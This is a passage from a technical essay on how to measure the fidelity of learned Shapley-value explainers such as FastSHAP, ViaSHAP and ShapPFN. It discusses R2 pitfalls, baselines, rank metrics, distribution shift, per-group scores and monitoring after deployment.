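| C | 11 | 5 | 2 |

Three explainers then get these scores:

| Explainer | R2 within inputs, averaged | Pooled R2 | R2 per feature, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 11, 5 and 1 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0 |
| Exact for distance and traffic, always 1 for rain | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.667 |
| Exact, plus one minute on every feature | 0.941 | 0.943 | −0.5 |

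The first explainer gives every delivery the same explanation. It scores 0.962 on the first two measures because distance always matters more than traffic, and traffic more than rain. The per-feature score of 0 shows that it doesn't distinguish one late delivery from another. In the second row, the per-feature scores of 1, 1 and 0 also show which feature the explainer fails to track.

However, when a feature's attributions barely vary, even small errors can greatly lower its R2. The third explainer reproduces every difference between the deliveries but scores worse than the one whose output doesn't depend on its input, because its constant error of one minute is large compared with the variation. It is therefore best to report R2 per feature alongside the other scores.

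A few very low scores can also dominate an average of R2 over inputs, because R2 has no lower limit. Alkhatib and colleagues report an average of −0.024 for FastSHAP on the MC1 dataset, with a standard deviation of 9.964 across inputs. These figures are only possible if at least one input scored below −90. If one of the 994 test inputs scored −314 and all the others scored 0.29, the average and standard deviation would be about the same.

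The average cosine similarity on the same data was 0.789, so the R2 probably understates how useful FastSHAP was on typical inputs. A median is less sensitive to extreme inputs. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural networks that model physical equations, scores each test input separately and reports the median and the range of the middle half of the scores.

In describing their experiment, Sena and Azevedo don't specify how they combined inputs, features or classes. How classes are combined can also affect R2. In a two-class model, the attributions for one class are those for the other with the signs reversed, so the second class adds no information about the explainer. Pooling both classes in the loan example would still raise the R2 from 0.978 to 0.986, because the reference values would then average zero and have a larger spread around their mean.

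### When the metrics disagree

The next table shows cases where R2, cosine similarity and Spearman correlation lead to different conclusions. The last row comes from the version of ViaSHAP that fills in absent features from background rows.

| Explainer and dataset | R2 | Cosine similarity | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapPFN, tic-tac-toe | 0.958 | 0.983 | 0.848 |
| ShapPFN without Shapley loss, blood donation | −0.826 | 0.698 | 0.607 |
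| ViaSHAP, Higgs | 0.977 | 0.991 | 0.870 |
| ViaSHAP, Bank32nh | 0.870 | 0.948 | 0.648 |
| ViaSHAP with background rows, phonemes | −8.204 | 0.347 | 0.845 |

The tic-tac-toe data have nine features, one per square. If the first and second features in a ranking swapped places, the third and fourth swapped, and so on, the Spearman correlation with the original ranking would still be 0.933, so an average of 0.848 means more reordering than that. Near-ties are a likely cause, since the four corners of the board play equivalent roles, and so do the four edges. Small errors can reorder squares with similar attributions while hardly affecting R2.

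Much of the error on the blood-donation data may be in the scale of the attributions. For a single input with a positive cosine similarity, R2 can't exceed the square of that similarity, because rescaling can't correct errors in direction. With a cosine of 0.698, R2 is therefore at most about 0.49. If the reference values average zero, attributions that are about 1.8 times too large overall would lower R2 to −0.826. This calculation is rough because the figures are averages over 50 inputs, but it suggests that dividing all the attributions by a constant could remove much of the error.

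Adding a constant error of 1 to each of the four exact values in the loan example leaves the Spearman correlation at 1 but lowers R2 to about −23. A constant error like this could explain the phoneme result.

Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that R2 is consistent with the other two measures, and the three do mostly rank their 25 datasets in a similar order. But Higgs, a particle-physics dataset, is seventh by R2 and only 20th by Spearman correlation. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which includes tests of an amortized explainer for text, also measures fit and order separately. It uses squared error to measure how well the explainer fits the reference scores, and Spearman correlation to measure how well the explainer has learned their order.

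A low Spearman correlation isn't always serious, because the measure counts a swap between two negligible features as much as a swap between the top two. In tests with 60 or more features, *PolySHAP* was very good at finding the five most important features but had a clearly lower Spearman correlation than its competitors. The paper suggests that features with small Shapley values caused most of the difference. Bank32nh has 32 features, so its correlation of 0.648 may have a similar cause, but the published averages don't show where in the ranking the errors are.

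### Always returning the average attribution

The explainer that always returned 11, 5 and 1 is a useful baseline because anyone can build it by averaging some reference values. Any trained explainer should do better. The baseline's score depends on which inputs researchers explain.

With conditional Shapley values, the baseline is weak if the explained inputs come from the same population as the background data. For any coalition S, the average of v(S) over all inputs is then the model's average output. Adding a feature therefore doesn't change v(S) on average, so every feature's average attribution is zero. The baseline returns only zeros and has a pooled R2 of 0. The same holds for marginal Shapley values if the features are independent or the model has no interactions.

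The baseline gets stronger when the explained inputs differ systematically from the background. A bank that explains only rejected applications, for example, will probably find that low income counts against most of them. A fixed reference row can have the same effect if it is unlike most inputs. Neither ViaSHAP's results nor ShapPFN's include a score for this baseline, so we don't know how close it could come to their R2.

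Evidence from other settings suggests that averages can capture much about a feature's importance but less about its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) studied features inside a language model, many of which are inactive in any given sentence. For each of 100 sentences, the researchers compared that sentence's attributions with attributions averaged over the dataset, and checked both by switching features off.

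The sentence-specific attributions at first seemed better at identifying both important features and the direction of their effects. When the comparison included only active features, they were still better at identifying direction but no longer better at identifying importance. Much of what they had added about importance was apparently just which features were active.

*BASED-XAI* (2022) used explanations of a model trained on census data to decide which features to remove first. The resulting curves were steeper at first when each row had its own removal order than when all rows shared one average order, so the individual explanations contained useful information about importance that the average lacked. An R2 reported without the average explanation as a baseline doesn't show whether the same is true of a new explainer.

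### Explaining a model without querying it

An explainer can also score well by learning patterns that most models of the same data would share. If deliveries over longer distances usually take more time, almost any reasonable model of delivery time will give distance a positive attribution for a long trip. An explainer could predict this without testing the model.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) tested how far this approach can go with *ExplainerPFN*, an explainer that shares its name with the paper. It receives a new table of inputs and the model's predictions for them. It can't run the model on altered inputs and gets no example explanations for the table.

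They trained it on synthetic tables:

1. Generate a table from a random network of causes and effects, and choose one column as the outcome.
2. Train a small neural network to predict that outcome.
3. Calculate Shapley values for the network, exactly when there are few features and by sampling otherwise.
4. Train ExplainerPFN to predict these values from the inputs and the network's predictions.

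Its Pearson correlation with exact SHAP values for a random forest with 500 trees ranged from 0.098 to 0.897 across 11 real datasets, with a median of 0.443. For a small neural network trained on the same datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.058 to 0.880.

Unlike R2, these correlations ignore errors of scale. Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge that ExplainerPFN often gets the relative size of different features' attributions wrong. But the square of each correlation is an upper limit on R2 for the same values. That limit is about 0.80 for the best dataset, which contains measurements of banknotes, and about 0.20 for the median one.

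An R2 above 0.9 would therefore be well beyond what ExplainerPFN could reach on most of these datasets. The gap is smaller on the banknote data, where ShapPFN's R2 of 0.965 is still better than 0.80, but the comparison is rough because the two studies explained different models. ExplainerPFN also did worse on datasets with more features, and Sena and Azevedo tested ShapPFN only on small tables, where learning shared patterns is likely to work best.

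A few reference explanations can make this kind of baseline much stronger. Fonseca and Stoyanovich also trained ordinary regression models on two to ten exact explanations per dataset to predict attributions. With ten, the best correlation with the random forest's SHAP values was 0.962, which allows an R2 of up to 0.925. With two, no regression model exceeded 0.42 on any dataset, so the results don't support their claim that two examples are enough for high fidelity.

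Even a high score for ExplainerPFN wouldn't show that it had identified how a particular model works. In the earlier example, f = x₁ and g = 11x₁ − 10x₂ make the same predictions whenever the two features are equal. ExplainerPFN would receive the same information about both models and return the same attributions, but the models' marginal Shapley values are very different. Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge that their explainer aims to be true to the data instead of the model. They recommend using it for preliminary checks and using methods that can query the model whenever possible.

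A useful test for an explainer with access to the model is to train a second model on the same data and calculate that model's reference Shapley values. If the explainer's output matches the second model's values almost as well as the first model's, its R2 is weak evidence that it has learned anything specific to the first model.

### Training that simplifies the model

ViaSHAP and ShapPFN might also score well because their training makes the model easier to explain. This is an inference from their loss functions, as neither paper measures the effect.

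In the delivery model, even the exact Shapley values have a loss of 6.25, because of the 5-minute bonus for distance and traffic together. This loss grows with the square of the bonus, so a network that halved the bonus to 2.5 minutes would cut the loss to about 1.6. The loss therefore penalizes interactions, though these numbers are only illustrative because real networks predict class scores instead of minutes.

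A model with weaker interactions between features is easier to explain. If it has no interactions, a feature's marginal or fixed-baseline Shapley value depends only on that feature's own value, so the explainer has to learn only one curve per feature. In the delivery model, the correct attribution for distance also depends on traffic. R2 could therefore rise because the model being explained became simpler, even if the explainer were no better at describing complicated models.

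The published experiments fit this account but don't confirm it. When Alkhatib and colleagues increased the weight of the Shapley loss, the attributions came closer to the reference, and prediction accuracy hardly changed until the weight exceeded about 200. The interactions may have become weaker, or the network may have learned better attributions.

When Sena and Azevedo increased the weight from 1 to 50, ROC-AUC fell from 0.829 to 0.777. Lost interactions could explain the drop, but agreement with KernelSHAP also fell, so training may just have gone badly.

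Tic-tac-toe is a good test for lost interactions because winning depends on three marks in a row. ShapPFN had a ROC-AUC of 0.722 on this task, compared with 0.899 for a random forest, so its R2 of 0.958 is for explanations of a model that predicts much less accurately than the forest. But nanoTabPFN, which has no Shapley loss, scored 0.689, so the loss doesn't seem to be the reason ShapPFN did poorly.

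Researchers could test more directly whether the Shapley loss makes a network easier to explain by training the same kind of separate explainer for two networks, one trained with the loss and one without. If the explainer's R2 were much higher for the first, the loss had probably made that network easier to explain. Alkhatib and colleagues trained FastSHAP only on ViaSHAP networks, so their comparison can't show this. Researchers could also measure the R2 between each network's outputs on masked inputs and the outputs predicted from its exact Shapley values. In the delivery example, this R2 was 0.865, and without interactions it would be 1.

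### Baselines and companion metrics

A baseline makes R2 easier to interpret, because the usual comparison with a single overall mean is often too easy to beat. Let B be the baseline's R2 on the same values. The share of the baseline's squared error that the explainer removes is

$$1-\frac{1-R^2}{1-B}$$

A high R2 can make an explainer's improvement over a baseline look larger than it is. An explainer with an R2 of 0.963 has 93% less squared error than a baseline that scores 0.50, but only 63% less than one that scores 0.90. In the late-delivery example, the explainer that always gives rain one minute has a pooled R2 of 0.987, but the average-attribution baseline already has 0.962, so the explainer removes only two thirds of the baseline's error.

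The average-attribution baseline takes almost no computation once reference values exist, though its averages should come from inputs outside the test set. A regression model trained on ten reference explanations takes only slightly more and can be a much stronger baseline. Comparing the explainer with a second model's reference values takes more work, but it is the most direct test of whether the attributions are specific to one model.

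No baseline would reveal the missing feature in the loan example if the explainer were otherwise accurate. Other metrics can help, but they need to suit how people will use the explanations. *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (2026) compares approximate and exact SHAP values using average absolute error relative to a typical scale, Kendall's tau, and whether the top feature matches. Kendall's tau compares the number of feature pairs in the right order with the number in the wrong order.

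In the loan example, agreement on the top feature would be perfect. If applicants receive two reasons, agreement on the top two matters, and the explainer gets only one of them right. The absolute error is 0.06, or about 10% of the total size of the attributions, while the squared error is only about 2% of their spread. Absolute error is therefore more sensitive to small attributions, but R2 for each feature across many applicants would show the problem most clearly. If the explainer always returned zero for age, its R2 for age could not be above 0.

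Rank measures should also apply to individual explanations, because errors on individual inputs can cancel out in rankings of overall importance, such as those in *Decision-Value Attribution*. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) ranked features by the overall size of their separate effects and compared the rankings with those from three SHAP methods on five datasets. The average correlations were between 0.91 and 0.93, but the paper warns that this doesn't show that the explanations agree on individual inputs.

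Since the reference ranking can change between runs, researchers should also measure how often two independent reference runs disagree. If the two runs rank different features first for 5% of inputs, a similar rate of disagreement between the explainer and the reference isn't evidence of a bad explainer. Scores for the median input and the worst few percent are also worth reporting, because an average can hide failures on particular inputs or groups of people.

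## Whether a score on sampled inputs holds in deployment

Scores for the worst inputs are useful only if the test sample contains inputs like the ones people will later want explained. The squared error and variance in R2 are both averages over a set of inputs, so the score depends on the input distribution as well as the explainer. A bank that measures an R2 of 0.97 on last year's applicants can expect the same score in deployment only if future applicants are similar.

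KernelSHAP runs the model again for every new input, so an unfamiliar input doesn't by itself make the estimate worse. An amortized explainer such as FastSHAP has to generalize from its training inputs. Jethani and colleagues proved that the best possible FastSHAP network gives exact Shapley values, but only "almost surely" under the distribution of its training inputs, so it may still be wrong on any set of inputs that has zero probability under that distribution. If a delivery company has never sent anything farther than 10 km, 12 km trips form such a set, and the explainer could return any attributions for them without changing its training loss.

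Large errors on rare inputs can also go unnoticed, because these inputs contribute little to an average. A network that lowers its squared error by 0.001 on 98% of inputs can raise it by up to 0.049 on the other 2% without increasing the average.

This section is about the inputs people want explained, not the mixed rows inside the value function. R2 can change between testing and deployment in at least three ways, even if the explainer and model stay the same.

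### The spread of the reference values changes

Suppose half of the bank's applicants have low incomes and half have high incomes, and an explainer's attributions for income have a mean squared error of 0.001 in both groups. The reference values average −0.195 in the low-income group and +0.195 in the high-income group, with a variance of 0.002 within each group. The difference between the two averages adds about 0.038, so the variance over all applicants is 0.04.

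| Inputs explained | Mean squared error | Variance of reference values | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.975 |
| Low-income applicants only | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| A more varied population | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.988 |

If the bank explains only rejections and nearly all of them go to low-income applicants, R2 falls from 0.975 to 0.5 even though the attributions are as accurate as before. In the last row, R2 rises even though the error doubles.

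Whether the lower score matters depends on the use. A typical error is about 0.03 in the first two rows, so a rejected applicant who wants to know roughly how much income counted is no worse off. An error that size is a problem for an analyst comparing rejected applicants with each other, because their reference values typically differ from the group's average by only about 0.045. Reporting the mean squared error next to R2 lets readers tell whether a lower R2 comes from a less accurate explainer or a narrower set of inputs.

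### The mix of inputs changes

An explainer can also do badly on a group that is rare in the test data but common in deployment. Suppose 2% of test inputs belong to a group with a mean squared error of 0.02 and a reference variance of 0.015. The mean squared error on all other inputs is 0.0005, the overall reference variance is 0.03, and both groups have the same average reference value.

The overall error is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0005 = 0.00089, which gives an R2 of 0.97. Within the small group, R2 is 1 − 0.02/0.015, or −0.33, so the explainer does worse there than a constant guess.

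If the group makes up 30% of inputs in deployment, perhaps because the bank has started lending to students, the error rises to 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.0005 = 0.00635. The variance falls slightly, to 0.0257, because the group's own values vary less. Overall R2 drops to about 0.75, even though the explainer's error on each group is the same as in the test.

A small test sample may not contain anyone from the group. The probability that 50 random inputs include nobody from a 2% group is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 36%. In that case, the developer would see an R2 of about 0.98. It takes 149 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one member, and one member is too few to estimate the group's score.

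### The background changes

Shapley values compare an input with a background set, so they can become outdated even if the explainer was perfect when its developers trained it. In a linear model with coefficient β, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is β(x − μ), where μ is the feature's average in the background. Suppose the average later moves to μ + δ and the developers update the background for their reference. The new reference value is β(x − μ − δ), so the old explainer is wrong by βδ on every input. If the feature's standard deviation σ hasn't changed and the new inputs come from the new population, then

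$$R^2=1-\frac{\beta^2\delta^2}{\beta^2\sigma^2}=1-\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2}$$

A shift of half a standard deviation gives an R2 of 0.75 for that feature, and a full standard deviation gives 0.

In the linear part of the delivery model, distance gets an attribution of 4 minutes for a 4 km trip when the background average is 2 km. If the average rises by half a standard deviation, to 2.5 km, the attribution for the same trip should fall to 3 minutes, but an explainer trained on the old background still returns 4.

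Pooled R2 can stay high despite this. If a linear model has ten equally important features and only one shifts by half a standard deviation, the pooled score is still 0.975. Checking the sum of the attributions is more sensitive here, because that sum now exceeds the prediction minus the new base value by one minute. FastSHAP's correction step would fix the total by subtracting the excess evenly from all ten features, so distance would still be 0.9 minutes too high and the other nine features would each be 0.1 minutes too low.

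In ExplainerPFN, Fonseca and Stoyanovich use a correction that happens to suit this case better, shifting each feature's attributions so that they average zero across the dataset. For the outdated delivery explainer, the average attribution for distance over current deliveries would be one minute too high, and subtracting it would remove the whole error. But the correction assumes that the explained inputs are a fair sample of the background population. If a bank explained only rejections, the correction would hide the fact that low income counts against most of them. And in a model with interactions, a change in average traffic also changes the attributions for distance, by different amounts for different deliveries.

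An old background can be a deliberate choice. A bank may want to compare every applicant with the applicants of one fixed year, so that explanations stay comparable over time. The explainer then uses the right background, and it should be scored against Shapley values computed with that background rather than an updated one.

### ShapPFN beyond its test tables

ShapPFN's average R2 of 0.963 comes from 50 inputs in each of 14 datasets. Even if all 50 explanations for one dataset were good, the share of bad ones in the population could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. Fifty inputs are enough to show that an explainer works on typical rows, but give little information about rare ones.

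The scores are more encouraging about changes in the number of features. The synthetic tables that Sena and Azevedo used for pre-training had at most five features and 200 rows. Six of the 14 test datasets have four or five features, and their R2 scores average 0.962. The other eight have six to ten features, more than any pre-training table, and average 0.963. Neither the increase from five features to as many as ten nor the change from synthetic to real tables visibly lowered R2.

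Attribution fidelity is much harder to judge on larger tables. Sena and Azevedo measured prediction accuracy on 45 datasets, but 31 of them, with 16 to 76 features each, have no R2 score. ShapPFN outputs attributions for those tables just as quickly, and its predictions there are competitive, so a user could easily assume the attributions are equally good.

None of the 14 scores tests a change over time or between populations, since the explained rows come from the same dataset as the labeled rows that ShapPFN receives. Unlike FastSHAP, ShapPFN can be given newer labeled rows without being retrained, and its predictions and attributions may then adapt. Nobody has reported whether its attributions would still agree with KernelSHAP's after such a change.

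### Tests of learned explainers on unfamiliar inputs

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 test how well learned Shapley explainers work on inputs unlike their training data. One that does is *OperatorSHAP*, which explains networks that model physical equations on a grid. Each grid cell counts as a feature, so a finer grid has more features. The paper compares explainers trained on every grid size with explainers trained without the size used in the test. The table gives the typical error, measured as the length of the error vector relative to that of the reference vector.

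| Equation and grid | Trained on all sizes | Test size left out |
|---|---|---|
| Burgers (fluid flow), 256 cells | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Burgers, 1,024 cells | 0.480 | 0.481 |
| Heat in two dimensions, 256 cells | 0.129 | 0.203 |
| Heat in two dimensions, 1,024 cells | 0.391 | 0.763 |

The explainer for the Burgers equation was unaffected, even on a grid finer than any it had trained on. For the heat equation, the error nearly doubled on the finest grid, from 0.391 to 0.763. Part of that increase may come from the network's design, because one of its components was also sized for a coarser grid. Noise in the reference probably accounts for most of the 0.391, because Integrated Gradients should be almost exact on this nearly additive problem, yet its error was 0.394. That noise can't explain the increase to 0.763, since both explainers were compared with the same reference.

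An R2 computed on the model's outputs would not have revealed the problem. For heat on the finest grid, that score fell only from 1.000 to 0.998. The R2 against the reference attributions is at most one minus the squared relative error, and this upper bound fell from 0.85 to 0.42. The output score probably stayed high because the masked inputs differ greatly in how many cells they keep. An explainer whose attributions have the right total can predict much of the resulting difference in output without locating the important cells.

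In an older test on text, Yang and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier and its explainer on Yelp restaurant reviews, then applied both to sentences from movie reviews. The explainer's rank correlation with the reference Shapley values fell from 0.61 on restaurant reviews to about 0.50 on movie reviews, still slightly above the 0.46 that KernelSHAP reached with 100 samples. KernelSHAP took 1.6 seconds per sentence, and the explainer took 0.017 seconds.

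The true drop may be larger than the measured one. Sampled Shapley values are less stable for long texts, as Yang and colleagues found, so the references were probably more accurate for the short movie sentences than for the restaurant reviews. That should have raised the correlation on the movie sentences. Yang and colleagues advise against explaining predictions on data from another domain without verification, which seems right given how little evidence there is.

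In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap for learned explainers that break a language model's internal activity into a dictionary of simpler features. They write that the faithfulness of these explainers on unfamiliar inputs "has received little systematic attention". A dictionary learned from one kind of text covers the directions in which the model's activity varies on that text. On other text, such as text in another language, the activity varies in partly different directions, so the dictionary misses some of it. They prove that any such mismatch increases the error of reconstructing the activity from the dictionary's directions.

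Their remedy rotates the dictionary toward the new directions and refits it, using only the model's activity on new inputs. In their tests, this worked at least as well as retraining the dictionary on the new data. The dictionary is not a Shapley explainer, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But FastSHAP's training loss also needs only inputs and access to the model, so developers could keep training the explainer on live inputs without knowing the correct outcomes. Inputs that remain rare would still have little weight in the loss.

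### Predicting which explanations are unreliable

A developer may be able to tell in advance which inputs an explainer will handle badly. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) tests two ways to do this for amortized explainers. The first is to train 20 explainers that differ only in their random seed and measure how much their explanations of an input vary. The second is to train another network to predict the explainer's error, using noisy sampled Shapley values as the reference.

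They set a threshold so that a chosen share of inputs, such as half, counted as reliable. The next table shows the mean squared error against high-quality Shapley values on two tabular datasets and two text datasets. The last column can be calculated from the other two, because the errors of the two halves average to the overall error.

| Dataset | All inputs | Half judged reliable | Other half |
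|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.014 | under 0.003 | over 0.025 |
| News (article popularity) | 0.032 | under 0.025 | over 0.039 |
| Yelp (restaurant reviews) | 0.11 | under 0.07 | over 0.15 |
| Toxigen (toxic language) | 0.032 | under 0.007 | over 0.057 |

On the Adult data, the error in the unreliable half is more than eight times as large as in the reliable half, so the average of 0.014 describes neither half well. On the News data, the halves differ much less, either because the errors are more even or because the warning signs are worse at finding the large ones.

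For inputs above the threshold, Monteiro Paes and colleagues mixed the amortized explanation with a sampled one. This can help even if the sampled explanation is worse. For example, if their errors are uncorrelated, with variances of 0.03 and 0.06, the best weighted average has an error variance of 0.02. On the News and Toxigen data, replacing the doubtful explanations with sampled ones increased the error, while mixing the two reduced it.

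Yang and colleagues had earlier tried a related correction on every input, refining the amortized attributions with a few random orderings of the words. On restaurant reviews, refining with two orderings raised the correlation with the reference from 0.61 to 0.64, while sampling two orderings without the amortized attributions gave 0.52. With five orderings, refinement was only slightly better than sampling alone (0.71 against 0.69).

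*Selective Explanations* sets its threshold on the same dataset it tests on, which is its weakness in deployment. Monteiro Paes and colleagues split 4,000 inputs per dataset into a training half, a calibration quarter and a test quarter, so the calibration and test inputs were similar by design. Their error guarantee depends on that similarity. On unfamiliar inputs, the 20 explainers could all give the same wrong answer because they were trained on the same data. The network that predicts errors is also learned, and it can fail on the same inputs as the explainer.

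The threshold can still give a useful warning. If half of the calibration inputs passed but only 30% of live inputs do, the inputs have probably changed, and the developer should check the explainer again before relying on its old score.

### Scores for separate groups

An average score can hide worse explanations for some groups of people. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on the hospital's name. If explanations reveal this for men but not for women, doctors will distrust the model only when they treat men, and women will get more wrong diagnoses.

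One study compared the fidelity of explanations by sex in data on credit and student performance, and by race in data on criminal reoffending. It applied six explainers, including SHAP and LIME, to logistic regressions and neural networks. One measure of fidelity was how much the predicted probability changes when small random noise is added to every feature outside the explanation's top five. A large change suggests that the explanation left out something important.

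The groups differed significantly on this measure in 11 of 36 combinations of explainer, model and dataset, and seven of the 11 involved neural networks. Across all measures, which also included stability and sparsity, 30 of 162 comparisons (18.5%) were significant, compared with about eight expected by chance at the 5% level. SHAP had the largest number of significant gaps in fidelity.

Dai and colleagues' results are decent evidence that explanation quality can differ between groups, but their noise measure reflects the model as well as the explainer. If the model's output is more sensitive for one group, noise in the less important features will change it more for that group even if every feature ranking is perfect. Each comparison also used only five random splits of the data. They didn't measure error against reference Shapley values, which would better separate the explainer's effect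 from the model's.

To score groups separately, developers can draw a fixed number of test inputs from each group, say 200, instead of sampling in proportion. For each group g, they record the mean squared error e, the variance v and the average m of the reference values. They can then calculate the pooled R2 for any mix of groups. If p is a group's share of the inputs and m̄ is the overall average, then

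$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_g p_g\,e_g}{\sum_g p_g\,\bigl[v_g+(m_g-\bar m)^2\bigr]}$$

With this formula, the bank in the earlier example could have predicted the fall to 0.75 before it started lending to students.

The worst group's score is also worth reporting. Because the spread of reference Shapley values differs between groups, the same error can give one group a much lower R2 than another, so the table should include the errors. The lowest of many noisy scores also tends to be too low. If ten groups all have a true R2 of 0.95 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, the lowest will be about 0.92 on average. A more basic limit is that developers can score only the groups they have thought of, and the explainer's failures may follow some other pattern.

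### Confidence intervals and reweighting

A confidence interval shows how much a score could change if the developer drew another test sample from the same population. A simple way to get one is to resample the test inputs many times with replacement and recompute R2 each time. The resampling needs to draw whole inputs rather than single attributions, because errors on the same input tend to be related. Treating 50 inputs with ten features as 500 independent values would make the interval too narrow.

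Resampling can't add inputs that the sample lacks. In the 36% of samples that miss the small group entirely, the interval would be around 0.98 and, if the other errors varied little, would exclude the true score of 0.97. The same problem is larger when deployment inputs come from a wider population than the one sampled, because the interval accounts only for random sampling error.

Methods with stronger guarantees, such as conformal prediction, also depend on new cases resembling the sampled ones. Conformal prediction uses a calibration sample to build prediction sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), coverage held in all ten runs on each of four control datasets with no real shift. This matches the theory but gives no assurance that coverage will hold on data that do shift. Conformal intervals around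 attributions would have the same limit.

If developers know how the deployment inputs differ from the test inputs, they can reweight the test inputs and recompute R2 without new reference values. Each input's weight is the share of such inputs in deployment divided by their share in the test. In the earlier example, inputs from the small group get a weight of 0.30/0.02 = 15, and all others get 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71. On a large sample, the weighted R2 is 0.75.

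Reweighting makes the score less precise because a few inputs now carry much of the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With 1,000 test inputs, of which 20 belong to the group, the effective sample size is 200. With 50 inputs and one member of the group, it is 10, and that member's explanation carries 30% of the weight.

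Reweighting also can't help with inputs that never appeared in the test, such as the 12 km deliveries, because there are no test results for them to reweight. When the background has changed, reweighting gives the wrong answer even with plenty of data, because the old reference values were computed by comparing each input with the old population.

### Reference checks on live inputs

The most direct remedy is to keep testing after deployment. The developer picks live inputs at random, runs KernelSHAP on them with the current model and background, and compares the results with the attributions users saw. These checks cover changes in the spread, the mix and the background, so nobody has to predict them.

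Checks during deployment are practical because only a small share of inputs needs a reference explanation. If the KernelSHAP times that Sena and Azevedo report cover all 50 inputs of a dataset, one reference explanation took about 12 seconds on average and 80 seconds on the slowest dataset. A thousand checks would then take three to four hours on average and about 22 hours on the slowest dataset.

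Even a few checks can reveal a large change. Suppose the small group grows from 2% to 30% of inputs, and its errors are big enough to recognize. The chance that at least two of 20 random checks come from the group is 6% before the change and 99% after it. Smaller changes take longer to notice, and a failure that affects one input in a thousand could go unseen for months. The developer would find such failures sooner by checking more of the inputs that show a warning sign, but would then have to give those inputs less weight when estimating the overall score, because the checked inputs would no longer be a random sample.

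The explained model can also change, and a FastSHAP network trained for last month's model may be wrong about this month's, even on identical inputs. *OperatorSHAP* estimates that training an explainer saves computation only after roughly 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the equation and the method it replaces, and acknowledges that few people outside industry need that many before the model changes. ViaSHAP and ShapPFN avoid a mismatch between explainer and model because one network produces both the predictions and the attributions, but each retrained version still needs a new score.

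Monitoring the attributions themselves requires no reference values. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) looks for changes in the distribution of a model's Shapley values, and detected input shifts better than the best methods it was compared with. The approach can't predict how much the model's accuracy will fall without further assumptions about the kind of shift. If the attributions come from an amortized explainer, the monitor also depends on that explainer being right. For example, if the explainer always returned zero for age, the age attributions would stay the same even if applicants became older or the model began to treat them differently.

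If the explainer and the reference Shapley values use the same outdated background set, comparing them on live inputs can't reveal the problem. The developer has to check separately that the rows in the background set still represent the comparison users want.
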